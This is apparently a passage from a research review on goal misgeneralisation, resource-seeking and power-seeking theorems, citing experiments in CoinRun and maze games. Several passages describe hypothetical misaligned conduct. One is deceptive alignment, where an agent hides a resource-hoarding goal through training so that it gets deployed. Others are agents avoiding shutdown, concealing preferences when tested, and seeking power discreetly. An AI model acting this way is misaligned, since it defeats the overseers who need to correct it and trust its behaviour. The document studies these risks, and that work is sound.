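An agent could also value resources as an end while still valuing the task. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to completing a task and 0.1 to each unit of a resource it has left afterward. If the task uses up two units, the agent gains 1 by completing it and loses 0.2. The agent therefore completes the task and earns full reward, so there is no error in its behavior for training to correct.

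Now suppose someone offers the agent 50 units to abandon the task. Accepting is worth 5 to the agent and completing the task is worth 0.8, so it takes the units. The agent had this preference throughout training, but nothing before the offer revealed it.

Training does limit how much such an agent can value resources. If it values each unit at $w$ and a task costs $c$ units, it will complete the task only if

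$$wc < 1.$$

Tasks that use at most two units can't rule out any $w$ below 0.5. A single task requiring 12 units would reveal that the agent in the example values units for their own sake, because it would keep the units, worth 1.2 to it, rather than complete the task. Tasks that require more units lower the limit on $w$ but never bring it to zero. If the most any task required were 1,000 units, a $w$ of 0.0009 would still be possible, and an agent with that $w$ would value an offer of 2,000 units more than completing a task.

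An agent that valued only the resource would refuse to spend two units on the task and so receive no reward. Whenever it spent them by chance, it would complete the task and receive a reward of 1, and the update would make spending more likely. Training on tasks that use up resources therefore discourages the simplest kind of hoarding, provided that the agent sometimes spends.

A hoarder that understood its training and planned beyond it would be an exception. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, in which a policy earns high reward mainly because doing so serves its own long-term goal. The hoarder would spend its units so that people would trust and deploy it and training would not change its goals. But a policy with almost any long-term goal would earn high reward this way, so the strategy does not depend on the special link between resources and reward.

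A goal can also persist through training with narrow exceptions of the kind Ngo and colleagues allow for. Suppose that 95 of 100 training tasks let a policy gather resources freely without losing reward, and the other five state a spending limit. A policy that gathers as much as it can unless the instructions state a limit would earn full reward on all 100. It would also gather as much as it could on a task where the limit is unstated because any person would take it for granted.

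In training without any exceptions, a policy that gathers only what each task needs would do as well as one that gathers as much as possible. It isn't obvious which a network would find easier to learn. The first policy requires the extra step of working out what each task needs. But if the exceptions became numerous and varied, it might well become the simpler one.

The 50-unit offer tempts the agent only because the total value it places on units keeps rising with their number. If that total could never exceed 0.5, no offer would be large enough. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the term "rapid swamping" for a much larger version of this problem, in which agents value something so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He argues that nobody has given good reason to expect misalignment to become that severe.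 Money helps people achieve many goals, but Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others.

Ngo and colleagues accept that a policy may learn several goals and that good ones may restrain bad ones, but they doubt this would work reliably in a very capable system. For example, a policy that wanted to make money and to be honest might consider a huge range of ways to make money. If its concept of honesty differed even slightly from people's, some of those ways would count as honest by its standard but not by theirs. The mixed-goal example shows that the relative strength of the goals also matters, and that it may be hard to infer from the training reward.

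Thorstad also doubts that a language model with broad training would make the maze agent's mistake. He points out that current models can easily explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be wrong. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the strategy, it answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game rewards opening chests.

Ngo and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that training selects goals for how well they perform and how well they suit the network's inductive biases, so a model does not choose its goals by working out what its developers wanted. A model could therefore know that spare keys are useless and still have learned to collect them. But understanding may help indirectly, because a network that already has a clear concept of completing the task as intended can probably learn to pursue that goal more easily than one that has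 to construct the concept from rewards alone.

### How a small value on the means can displace the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies how much harm follows when a reward function gives credit for a means to an end. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that learns rewards from her choices may not be able to tell which reason she has.

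They describe the error using two functions. The true reward $r$ covers what people want for its own sake, and the value function $V_*$ covers what they can expect from each state if the agent acts as well as possible. A faulty reward $\hat r$ blends the two to a degree $\beta$, between 0 and 1. Leaving aside its scale and any constant added to it,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)r + \beta V_*.$$

Their main example has three states. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ and moves to the instrumental state. There it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The table below gives the figures for $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. Its last column shows a simple faulty reward that differs from the true one only at the instrumental state.

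| State | True reward per step | Value relative to the common state | Faulty reward per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

One round of the intended cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The true reward for a round is 20 minus a penalty of 1, which averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. The faulty reward for a round is 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state gives 1 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays there permanently, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible for any policy.

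This result depends on the long wait. If $\varepsilon$ were 1/15, a round would take only 17 steps and yield about 1.24 per step under the same faulty reward, so the agent would keep going round.

The instrumental state has a high value because the prize is only one step away, so even a small $\beta$ adds a lot to its reward. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, staying becomes the best policy once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.06, and the faulty reward in the table corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.10. Raising $M$ to 200 lowers the threshold to about 0.015, because a larger prize makes the instrumental state more valuable. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If the degree of blending stays above a fixed positive minimum, however small, then a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$ make the best policy under the faulty reward earn a true average of −1.

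Their second theorem shows how such a reward can come from human feedback. In a common method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the training program assumes that they compare the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip is leading. Suppose each clip shows a single step from the same starting state. That state contributes equally to both clips, so the choice depends on the value of the states where the steps end. With unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states, the program learns the value function itself, up to a constant, which is complete blending ($\beta = 1$). In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 1/100$, an agent trained on that reward would stay at the instrumental state whenever $M$ was above about 1.01. Longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value.

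A similar case occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a reward function learned from people, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward there indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

Rewarding a means does not always cause this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a result that rewarding an agent for the advantage of each action, instead of the value of each state, leaves its best policies unchanged. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental state has an advantage of about −1.19, while moving on has an advantage of zero, so the agent would move on. Likewise, in the tool example, a useless second tool has no advantage even if the value function assigns a high value to holding tools. However,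 the researchers who established this result for exact advantages found that agents did poorly when a learned reward only approximated them.

All of this concerns reward misspecification, in which the reward function is faulty. Applying it to a goal inside a policy that learned from correct rewards is an inference, which treats $\hat r$ as the policy's own standard for judging outcomes. One obstacle to this inference is that if the agent stayed at the instrumental state during training, the correct reward would be −1 at every step, and training would push it to move on.

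The goal $\hat r$ could persist if every training task forced the agent to leave the instrumental state after one step. An agent pursuing $\hat r$ would then follow the intended cycle and earn the same 0.19 a step as an agent pursuing $r$. If a new task removed that limit, the agent pursuing $\hat r$ would stay at the instrumental state.

Gathering resources shares some of the features that make the three-state example so sensitive. An agent can often repeat it indefinitely, while a large project may take months to complete. But Marklund and colleagues proved their first theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect their exact blending formula to be too restrictive for real settings. Whether a network trained on real tasks would learn anything like $\hat r$ depends on how it represents the value of resources, which the theorems do not cover.

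## Theory of how widely resources are useful

The fourth step of Ngo and colleagues' argument is that many real tasks require resources. Running a company obviously takes money, and training a neural network takes computing power. Theory can help with the harder questions of whether resources are useful for most goals an agent might have and how much an agent would give up to get them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the thesis of instrumental convergence to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that makes success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates include resources, survival, information and protecting one's goals from interference. Many writers now group these as forms of power.

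The informal thesis doesn't specify how much of a resource is useful. An agent that wants only to fetch a coffee needs just enough money for one cup, and needs to survive only until the task is done. Ngo and colleagues therefore focus on agents with long-term, large-scale goals.

### Power as an average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. They define a state's power as the reward an agent could earn from there by acting as well as possible, averaged over many reward functions:

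$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent with reward function $R$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

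Suppose an agent has one coin. It can spend the coin now on outcome A, or keep it and later choose between B, C and D. Each outcome is permanent, and its reward stays the same at every step.

```
start ─┬─ spend the coin now ─── A
       └─ keep the coin ──────┬─ B
                              ├─ C
                              └─ D
```

If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent that has spent its coin gets 1/2 on average, while the agent that kept its coin gets 3/4 on average because it can choose the best of three outcomes. The power of each position is this average reward.

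Turner and colleagues predict what agents will do by counting reward functions. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four outcomes. Outcome A has the highest reward in six of these. In the other 18, B, C or D has the highest reward, so a patient agent would keep the coin.

Their main theorem extends this reasoning to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, neither of which overlaps with the remaining outcomes. If swapping states can turn the smaller set into part of the larger, then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown usually leaves only one outcome open, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid it.

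The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe which state it is in, and that its policy is the best possible. The word "tend" also depends on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions this way, since they usually try to specify a good one. Ngo and colleagues' fourth step concerns the tasks that developers train on. Those tasks may call for resources more often than random ones would, but the theorem can't establish that they do.

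The theorem also does not show that agents accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents with optimal policies would tend to do so, at the expense of other agents. One of their results suggests a limit. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the states differ in power by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent would therefore gain almost no power by picking up a tool that it could pick up or put down at any time, but it has more reason to acquire resources when it may not get another chance.

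They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a few with very large gains can raise it even if most favour a different route.

### Agents that are trained or imperfect

Real agents rarely have optimal policies, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. The condition applies to procedures that produce decisions from adjustable settings, such as a training method that takes a reward function. A procedure is retargetable if, for each setting that leads to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, $n$ rearrangements of that setting lead to the larger set instead. If these rearrangements are all distinct, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger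 set as to the smaller one. In the coin example, $n$ is 3. A procedure that always spent the coin, whatever its settings, would not be retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli use the game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better training methods are more retargetable. Suppose an agent's reward depends on which items it holds at the end. DQN, an early method of deep reinforcement learning, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, so changing the rewards can't make its agents go elsewhere. With a method that could explore three more rooms, swapping the rewards for a key and a sword could make an agent leave to fetch the sword. A useful training method has to work for many tasks, so this link between ability and retargetability is plausible. But the result is still based on a count of possible settings, which doesn't account for which ones developers are likely to choose.

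In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) call a goal training-compatible if the trained agent's action in every training state is the best one for that goal. In CoinRun, for example, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the training-compatible goals, and then consider a new situation where the agent can either shut down or continue.

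If the agent can't return to any training state, the rewards its goal assigns to the new states had no effect in training. Rearranging those rewards therefore produces another compatible goal. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. With $n$ such revisitable states and a patient enough agent, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when $n = 9$.

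This proof is about shutdown and doesn't mention resources. It also makes avoiding shutdown more attractive by assuming that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, and that no state has a negative reward. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is doubtful too, because inductive bias affects how goals extend to new situations. For example, Brown and Young's agents had regular preferences among objects they had not been trained to reach. An agent that had learned to finish its task and stop might well do the same in a new situation.

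### Objections and Tarsney's reply

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the leading theorems. According to Tarsney's summary, it finds that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophic risk. In later work, Thorstad argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

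Having more options can be useful under most reward functions without being worth a large loss of reward under most of them. In the coin example, suppose that keeping the coin reduces every later reward by 5. With rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0, the agent would keep it in only 12 of the 24 cases. If the reduction were 8, it would keep the coin in only six. Ngo and colleagues' fourth step depends only on the weaker claim that resources help with many training tasks. Thorstad's objection therefore damages this step less than their later claim that misaligned systems would seek power at humanity's expense.

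Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof. He points out that the theorems make specific assumptions about the agent's environment and its goals, usually that it maximises a sum of rewards over time. One earlier model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, deals directly with resources, but it divides the world into separate regions and sets particular rules for how resources produce more resources.

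His own version uses finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An agent's power in a given position is the range of lotteries it can bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the wider range of lotteries extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's range in this way, because they improve its chances whatever it is trying to achieve. He concedes that this is an idealisation. Real choices usually involve trade-offs. For example, an agent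 that spends an hour earning money has an hour less for its task.

When there are trade-offs, it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here for four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

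| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to make the good outcome more likely. Predicting the choice requires information about the agent's goals, whichever measure of power is used. Similarly, an agent's choice between a cash reserve and a risky investment depends on whether it cares more about avoiding the worst outcome or reaching the best.

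Tarsney thinks the results predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would want such power, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very large drawbacks. The results predict less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more is often risky. Ordinary training tasks are more like this world, so whether gathering resources helps depends on the details of each task.

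### Why usefulness in training carries over

In note 20 of their paper, Ngo and colleagues link the resource argument to instrumental convergence. They argue that what earns reward on many training tasks will probably stay useful afterwards for the same reasons. For example, an agent might learn to debug software and analyse data. More computing time makes success more likely on both tasks, so training reinforces getting it. After training, a company asks the agent to forecast sales, which it has never done before. Computing time can support almost any calculation, which is why it helped the agent earn reward in training and why it also helps with the new task.

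This makes a misgeneralised goal of acquiring resources harder to notice than the maze agent's goal of collecting keys. Hoarding keys lowered that agent's score, but an agent that valued computing time for its own sake could keep doing good work, because the extra time would often help.

The strength of the inference in note 20 depends on how closely training resembles use. Credits in a simulated shop might help an agent on thousands of training tasks but be worthless elsewhere. An agent that learned to value those particular credits would have an odd but fairly harmless goal. The inference is more plausible for things such as money and computing time, or for an agent that has learned a general concept of resources.

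### Two routes to the same behaviour

An agent that can plan may seek resources as a means to another goal even if it never gathered them in training. An agent that values resources in themselves learned to do so from training. Fourie (2025) draws a related distinction in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*. Some instrumental goals follow from the end that people give an AI system, because the system needs certain things to reach it. Similar-looking behaviour can also arise by accident from the way training, users and deployment interact.

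We can tell the two routes apart by checking whether the agent keeps acquiring a resource when more of it can no longer help with anything else. Suppose an agent has to render a film, which takes exactly 40 hours of computing time, and it already has 40 hours. Someone offers it more hours for a small fee. An agent that cares only about the film will decline, while one that values computing time in itself will keep buying as long as it values an hour more than the fee. The fee matters because an agent with no use for the extra hours might still accept them if they were free.

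Uncertainty complicates the test, because an agent that isn't sure 40 hours will be enough has a reason to acquire extra hours as a reserve. Suppose its chance of failure is 10%, each extra hour halves this chance, and an hour costs 1% of the value of finishing. The first three extra hours reduce the chance of failure by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, so they are worth buying. The fourth reduces it by only about 0.6 points, so an agent that cares only about the film stops at three. An agent that also values each hour at 10% of the film would keep buying. If the hours were free, both agents might keep acquiring them indefinitely.

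Researchers must also rule out other goals that the resources might serve before they can treat continued buying as evidence that the agent values resources as an end. An agent that aims to render as many films as possible may never have a surplus, and one with a hidden long-term goal could be saving the hours for later. Other goals are easier to rule out in a small game, where leftover keys are worth nothing when the episode ends. Declining the offer isn't conclusive either, because a capable agent might recognise the test and hide its preference.

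The two routes lead to different predictions. An agent that seeks resources as a means should stop once it has enough, and should switch to a more efficient method if one becomes available. How much it gathers depends on its final goal and how far ahead it plans. An agent that values resources in themselves may keep gathering them after its task is complete, or abandon the task if someone offers it enough resources.

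The right correction depends on whether the agent values resources as a means or in themselves. If resources are only a means, developers can give the agent a limited task and supply what it needs, which removes its reason to gather more. If its final goal is the problem, they have to change it. Penalising the agent for gathering resources may not be enough, since Ngo and colleagues warn that such feedback could inadvertently reward it for seeking power discreetly. If the agent values resources in themselves, a limited task doesn't remove its reason to acquire them. Developers would have to change how much it values them, for example by training it on tasks where a surplus lowers the reward.

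## Experiments with surface features and with wider training

Developers can try to prevent a proxy goal by adding training tasks in which pursuing it lowers the reward. Researchers have tested this remedy in small video games, where they control how often the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions. Most of the proxies in these games are surface features, such as a prize's usual location or its colour. Researchers can also use the games to study which of several proxies an agent learns, and whether later training removes it.

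### Agents that missed the prize

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels, so agents can't succeed by memorising a few. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Each trained for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

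In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. For the tests, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in capability, while one that missed the coin and reached the end of the level had pursued the wrong goal. They also estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this estimate, so the coin probably influenced them somewhat, though much less than the end of the level did.

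In a second game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

In another version of the maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time so that location was not a clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it could reach the gem only by going through the red line.

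This last choice is a misgeneralisation only if the designers cared about lines. The reward for reaching a yellow line doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward function still applies when the coin moves, so an agent that misses the coin gets a low score.

### One agent with two proxy goals

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated.

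To find out what the critic had learned in CoinRun, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level, where the wall was.

They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. Training could not have revealed this difference between the actor and the critic, because the solid wall had always stopped the agent where the critic's estimate was highest.

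The actor and the critic learned from the same rewards and shared the part of the network that processes the image, but they generalised differently. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. They add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values. This makes it harder to infer a system's goals from its value function. If a critic gave high values to situations where the agent had plenty of money, researchers would still have to check whether the policy pursued money.

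### Following a partner who is wrong

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce these failures, but Shah and colleagues found one in an agent that another team had built to study how agents learn by copying others. That agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it kept following its partner when the partner visited them in the wrong order.

In the test, the partner stayed throughout and followed the worst possible order. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected the penalties and tried another order. But in training, the partner had always followed the correct order. Because the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, the agent had learned to remember the route and continue alone, but it had never needed to assess whether the partner was reliable.

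Nobody had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, but its training also required the network to predict the partner's position relative to the agent. This extra task probably helped the network represent the partner, and so may have made following the partner easier to learn. The example shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the rewards are correct, but the rewards were not the only influence on what this network learned.

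Unlike the location of the coin, following the partner was also a means to reward, which makes it closer to the case of resources. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to copy them.

### How much variation removes a proxy

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and moving it in more levels reduced this further.

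Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. They trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth. In their published videos, this agent fetches the coin wherever it is, including in parts of the level where it never appeared in training. So training only had to vary the coin's position enough to make going for the coin the better policy.

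The maze proxy was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged this region for each new group of agents. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

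One possible reason is that heading for the corner was still a good start, since it brought the agent close to the cheese even if it then had to search nearby. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that ran past a moved coin got nothing for reaching the end. Gathering resources is more like heading for the corner, because it is often a useful first step even when a task requires much more. The maze result therefore supports Ngo and colleagues' claim that a policy can learn a proxy that doesn't correlate perfectly with reward.

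### Training against the worst case

Standard training maximises average reward, so a policy can fail badly on rare levels and still come close to the best possible average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (whose theorem about rare distinguishing levels describes this weakness) proposes training against the worst case instead. The proposal measures a policy's failure on a level by its regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on that level and the return the policy gets:

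$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, and an agent always runs right, so it misses the coin on those levels. The agent's regret is 1 on each of them and 0 on the rest, so its average regret is only 0.001.

Now suppose an adversary chooses the training levels and always picks those where the agent's regret is highest. It would choose levels with a moved coin, where the regret is 1. The agent can lower this regret only by learning to fetch the coin. The method is called "minimax expected regret" because it aims to find the policy whose worst regret is smallest. It no longer matters how rare the moved coins were, because the adversary can choose those levels any number of times.

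This can be proved for an agent that can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it encounters after training. If the agent can't observe everything about the level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee is weaker.

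Some levels may be impossible, for example because a wall surrounds the coin. Every policy earns 0 on such a level, so the regret is also 0, and an adversary looking for high regret would avoid it. An adversary looking for low reward could instead keep choosing impossible levels, and the agent would learn nothing.

Developers don't have to know in advance which proxy goal an agent might learn, since any proxy that makes the agent lose a lot of reward on some level will produce high regret there. This would help considerably in broad training, where nobody could list all the proxies.

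The guarantee limits how much reward the agent loses, though, not directly what it pursues. If hoarding resources lowered the reward by at most 1% on any task, a hoarding policy would have a worst-case regret of 1% and could survive training that stopped within 1% of the minimum. Minimax regret therefore helps with proxies that greatly lower the reward on rare tasks, but not with those that lower it slightly on many tasks.

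### What happened in the maze games

Real training can only approximate this ideal adversary. The researchers tested two approximations in three maze games, each on a 15-by-15 grid. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels in the original training set ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and the researchers also trained agents on sets with none.

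One method, prioritised level replay, draws levels from the original set and estimates the agent's regret on each. It stores the levels with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels, which lets it produce many similar ones.

Both regret-based methods usually trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than standard training did. In the game with cheese in the corner, standard training produced agents that went for the cheese only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing ones. Both regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some versions with less. The best results came from ACCEL when it had exact figures for the highest return possible on each level. It then avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even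 one in 100,000.

Those exact figures came from a program that solved each maze, and no such program exists for most real tasks. A more practical version estimates the best possible return on a level as the highest return the agent has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and their regret looked smaller than it was. The adversary therefore neglected the levels that the agents most needed to train on, and ACCEL did worse than standard training.

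The same problem could arise with resources. Suppose a system always gathers far more computing power than it needs. The best result on record for each task would then already include any loss in performance caused by hoarding, so hoarding would appear harmless when compared with that record.

The methods also depended on access to distinguishing levels. In the main tests, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and agents trained with no distinguishing levels pursued the proxy goal under every method. When its changes could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original set contained none. Such changes are easy to allow in a maze game, where moving the cheese gives another valid maze, but inventing realistic new tasks for a general-purpose system would be much harder.

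Even with the right tasks, the rewards have to be correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes a reliable reward on distinguishing levels, but acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. An adversary that searches for high regret could then seek out the faulty rewards and train the agent on them. The researchers hope that more capable AI systems will be better at finding the situations in which another system fails. In their games, more advanced adversaries generally gave better results, though ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests.

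### Goals that persist through later training

Developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages, so a goal learned early could affect what the system pursues later. Brown and Young studied this with agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in a maze. They first trained 12 agents, each on a single object, to cover every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more, for a total of 108.

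The tests used 24 objects, some with a colour or one of two shapes that had never appeared in training. Every possible pair made one test environment, 276 in all. Each agent played 100 episodes in each environment, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

The agents' preferences were consistent enough for simple object scores to predict 89.73% of them. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The figure excludes near-ties and comes from a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

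They also tried the harder task of predicting an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The corresponding figures for a version that used only the most recent training goal were 77.28% and 71.69%. Earlier goals therefore still affected the agent's preferences, even though later training had not rewarded the agent for pursuing them.

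One agent was trained first on a blue object and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue and for the shape of the first object. The second stage of training contained nothing blue, so pursuing blue things never reduced the agent's reward, and nothing pushed it to unlearn its preference for blue.

The finding most relevant to resources is that agents valued a feature such as red more when both training goals had it than when only the second did. Agents trained on two red goals also valued the second object's shape less than agents that had never trained on red. The colour already led them to the new object, so they had less to learn about its shape. Psychologists have described a similar effect, called blocking, in animals that learn to associate signals with food.

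Brown and Young's model explains how this happens. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level, here 1, and divides each increase among the object's features in proportion to their weights. Suppose again that shape has a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1. After training on a red ring, red has a value of 0.2 and the ring shape 0.8. A red cross starts with a value of 0.2 because it is red. Training on the cross then has to add only 0.8, of which 0.16 goes to red and 0.64 to the cross shape.

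The table continues this calculation for an agent that trains on a series of red objects, each with a new shape.

| Number of red objects so far | Value of red | Value of the newest shape |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Colour has a much smaller weight than shape, but by the tenth object it accounts for most of the goal's value because it is the only feature that every goal shares. Ngo and colleagues' argument has a similar structure, with resources in place of red and different real-world tasks in place of shapes. If this model held for large networks, a feature common to many tasks could come to dominate even when each task had a more obvious goal.

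There are three reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Brown and Young trained their agents on at most two goals, so the later rows of the table extend their model well beyond the evidence for it. Their agents also learned one goal after another, whereas broad training mixes tasks. Finally, red remains a good guide to reward throughout these calculations. In the same model, adding an unrewarded red object to the maze shifts credit away from colour and towards the shape of the goal, because the agent then has to tell two red objects apart. Tasks on which extra resources bring no reward might have a similar effect.

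### Why shape won in one maze and colour in another

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, whereas the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line mostly followed colour. Brown and Young link their result to earlier evidence that convolutional networks tend to classify objects by shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so this tendency can't explain the difference by itself.

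Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the preference for colour in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through a single colour channel, which is the red, green or blue layer of an image. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relied on the green channel could detect a yellow gem but might overlook a red line.

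The agents' choice of colour channel was arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining agents with a different random seed, and no other change, could alter their preferences. A few seeds produced agents that behaved very differently from the rest. The 89% figure for the yellow gem may therefore reflect those particular objects and training runs more than how agents treat colour in general.

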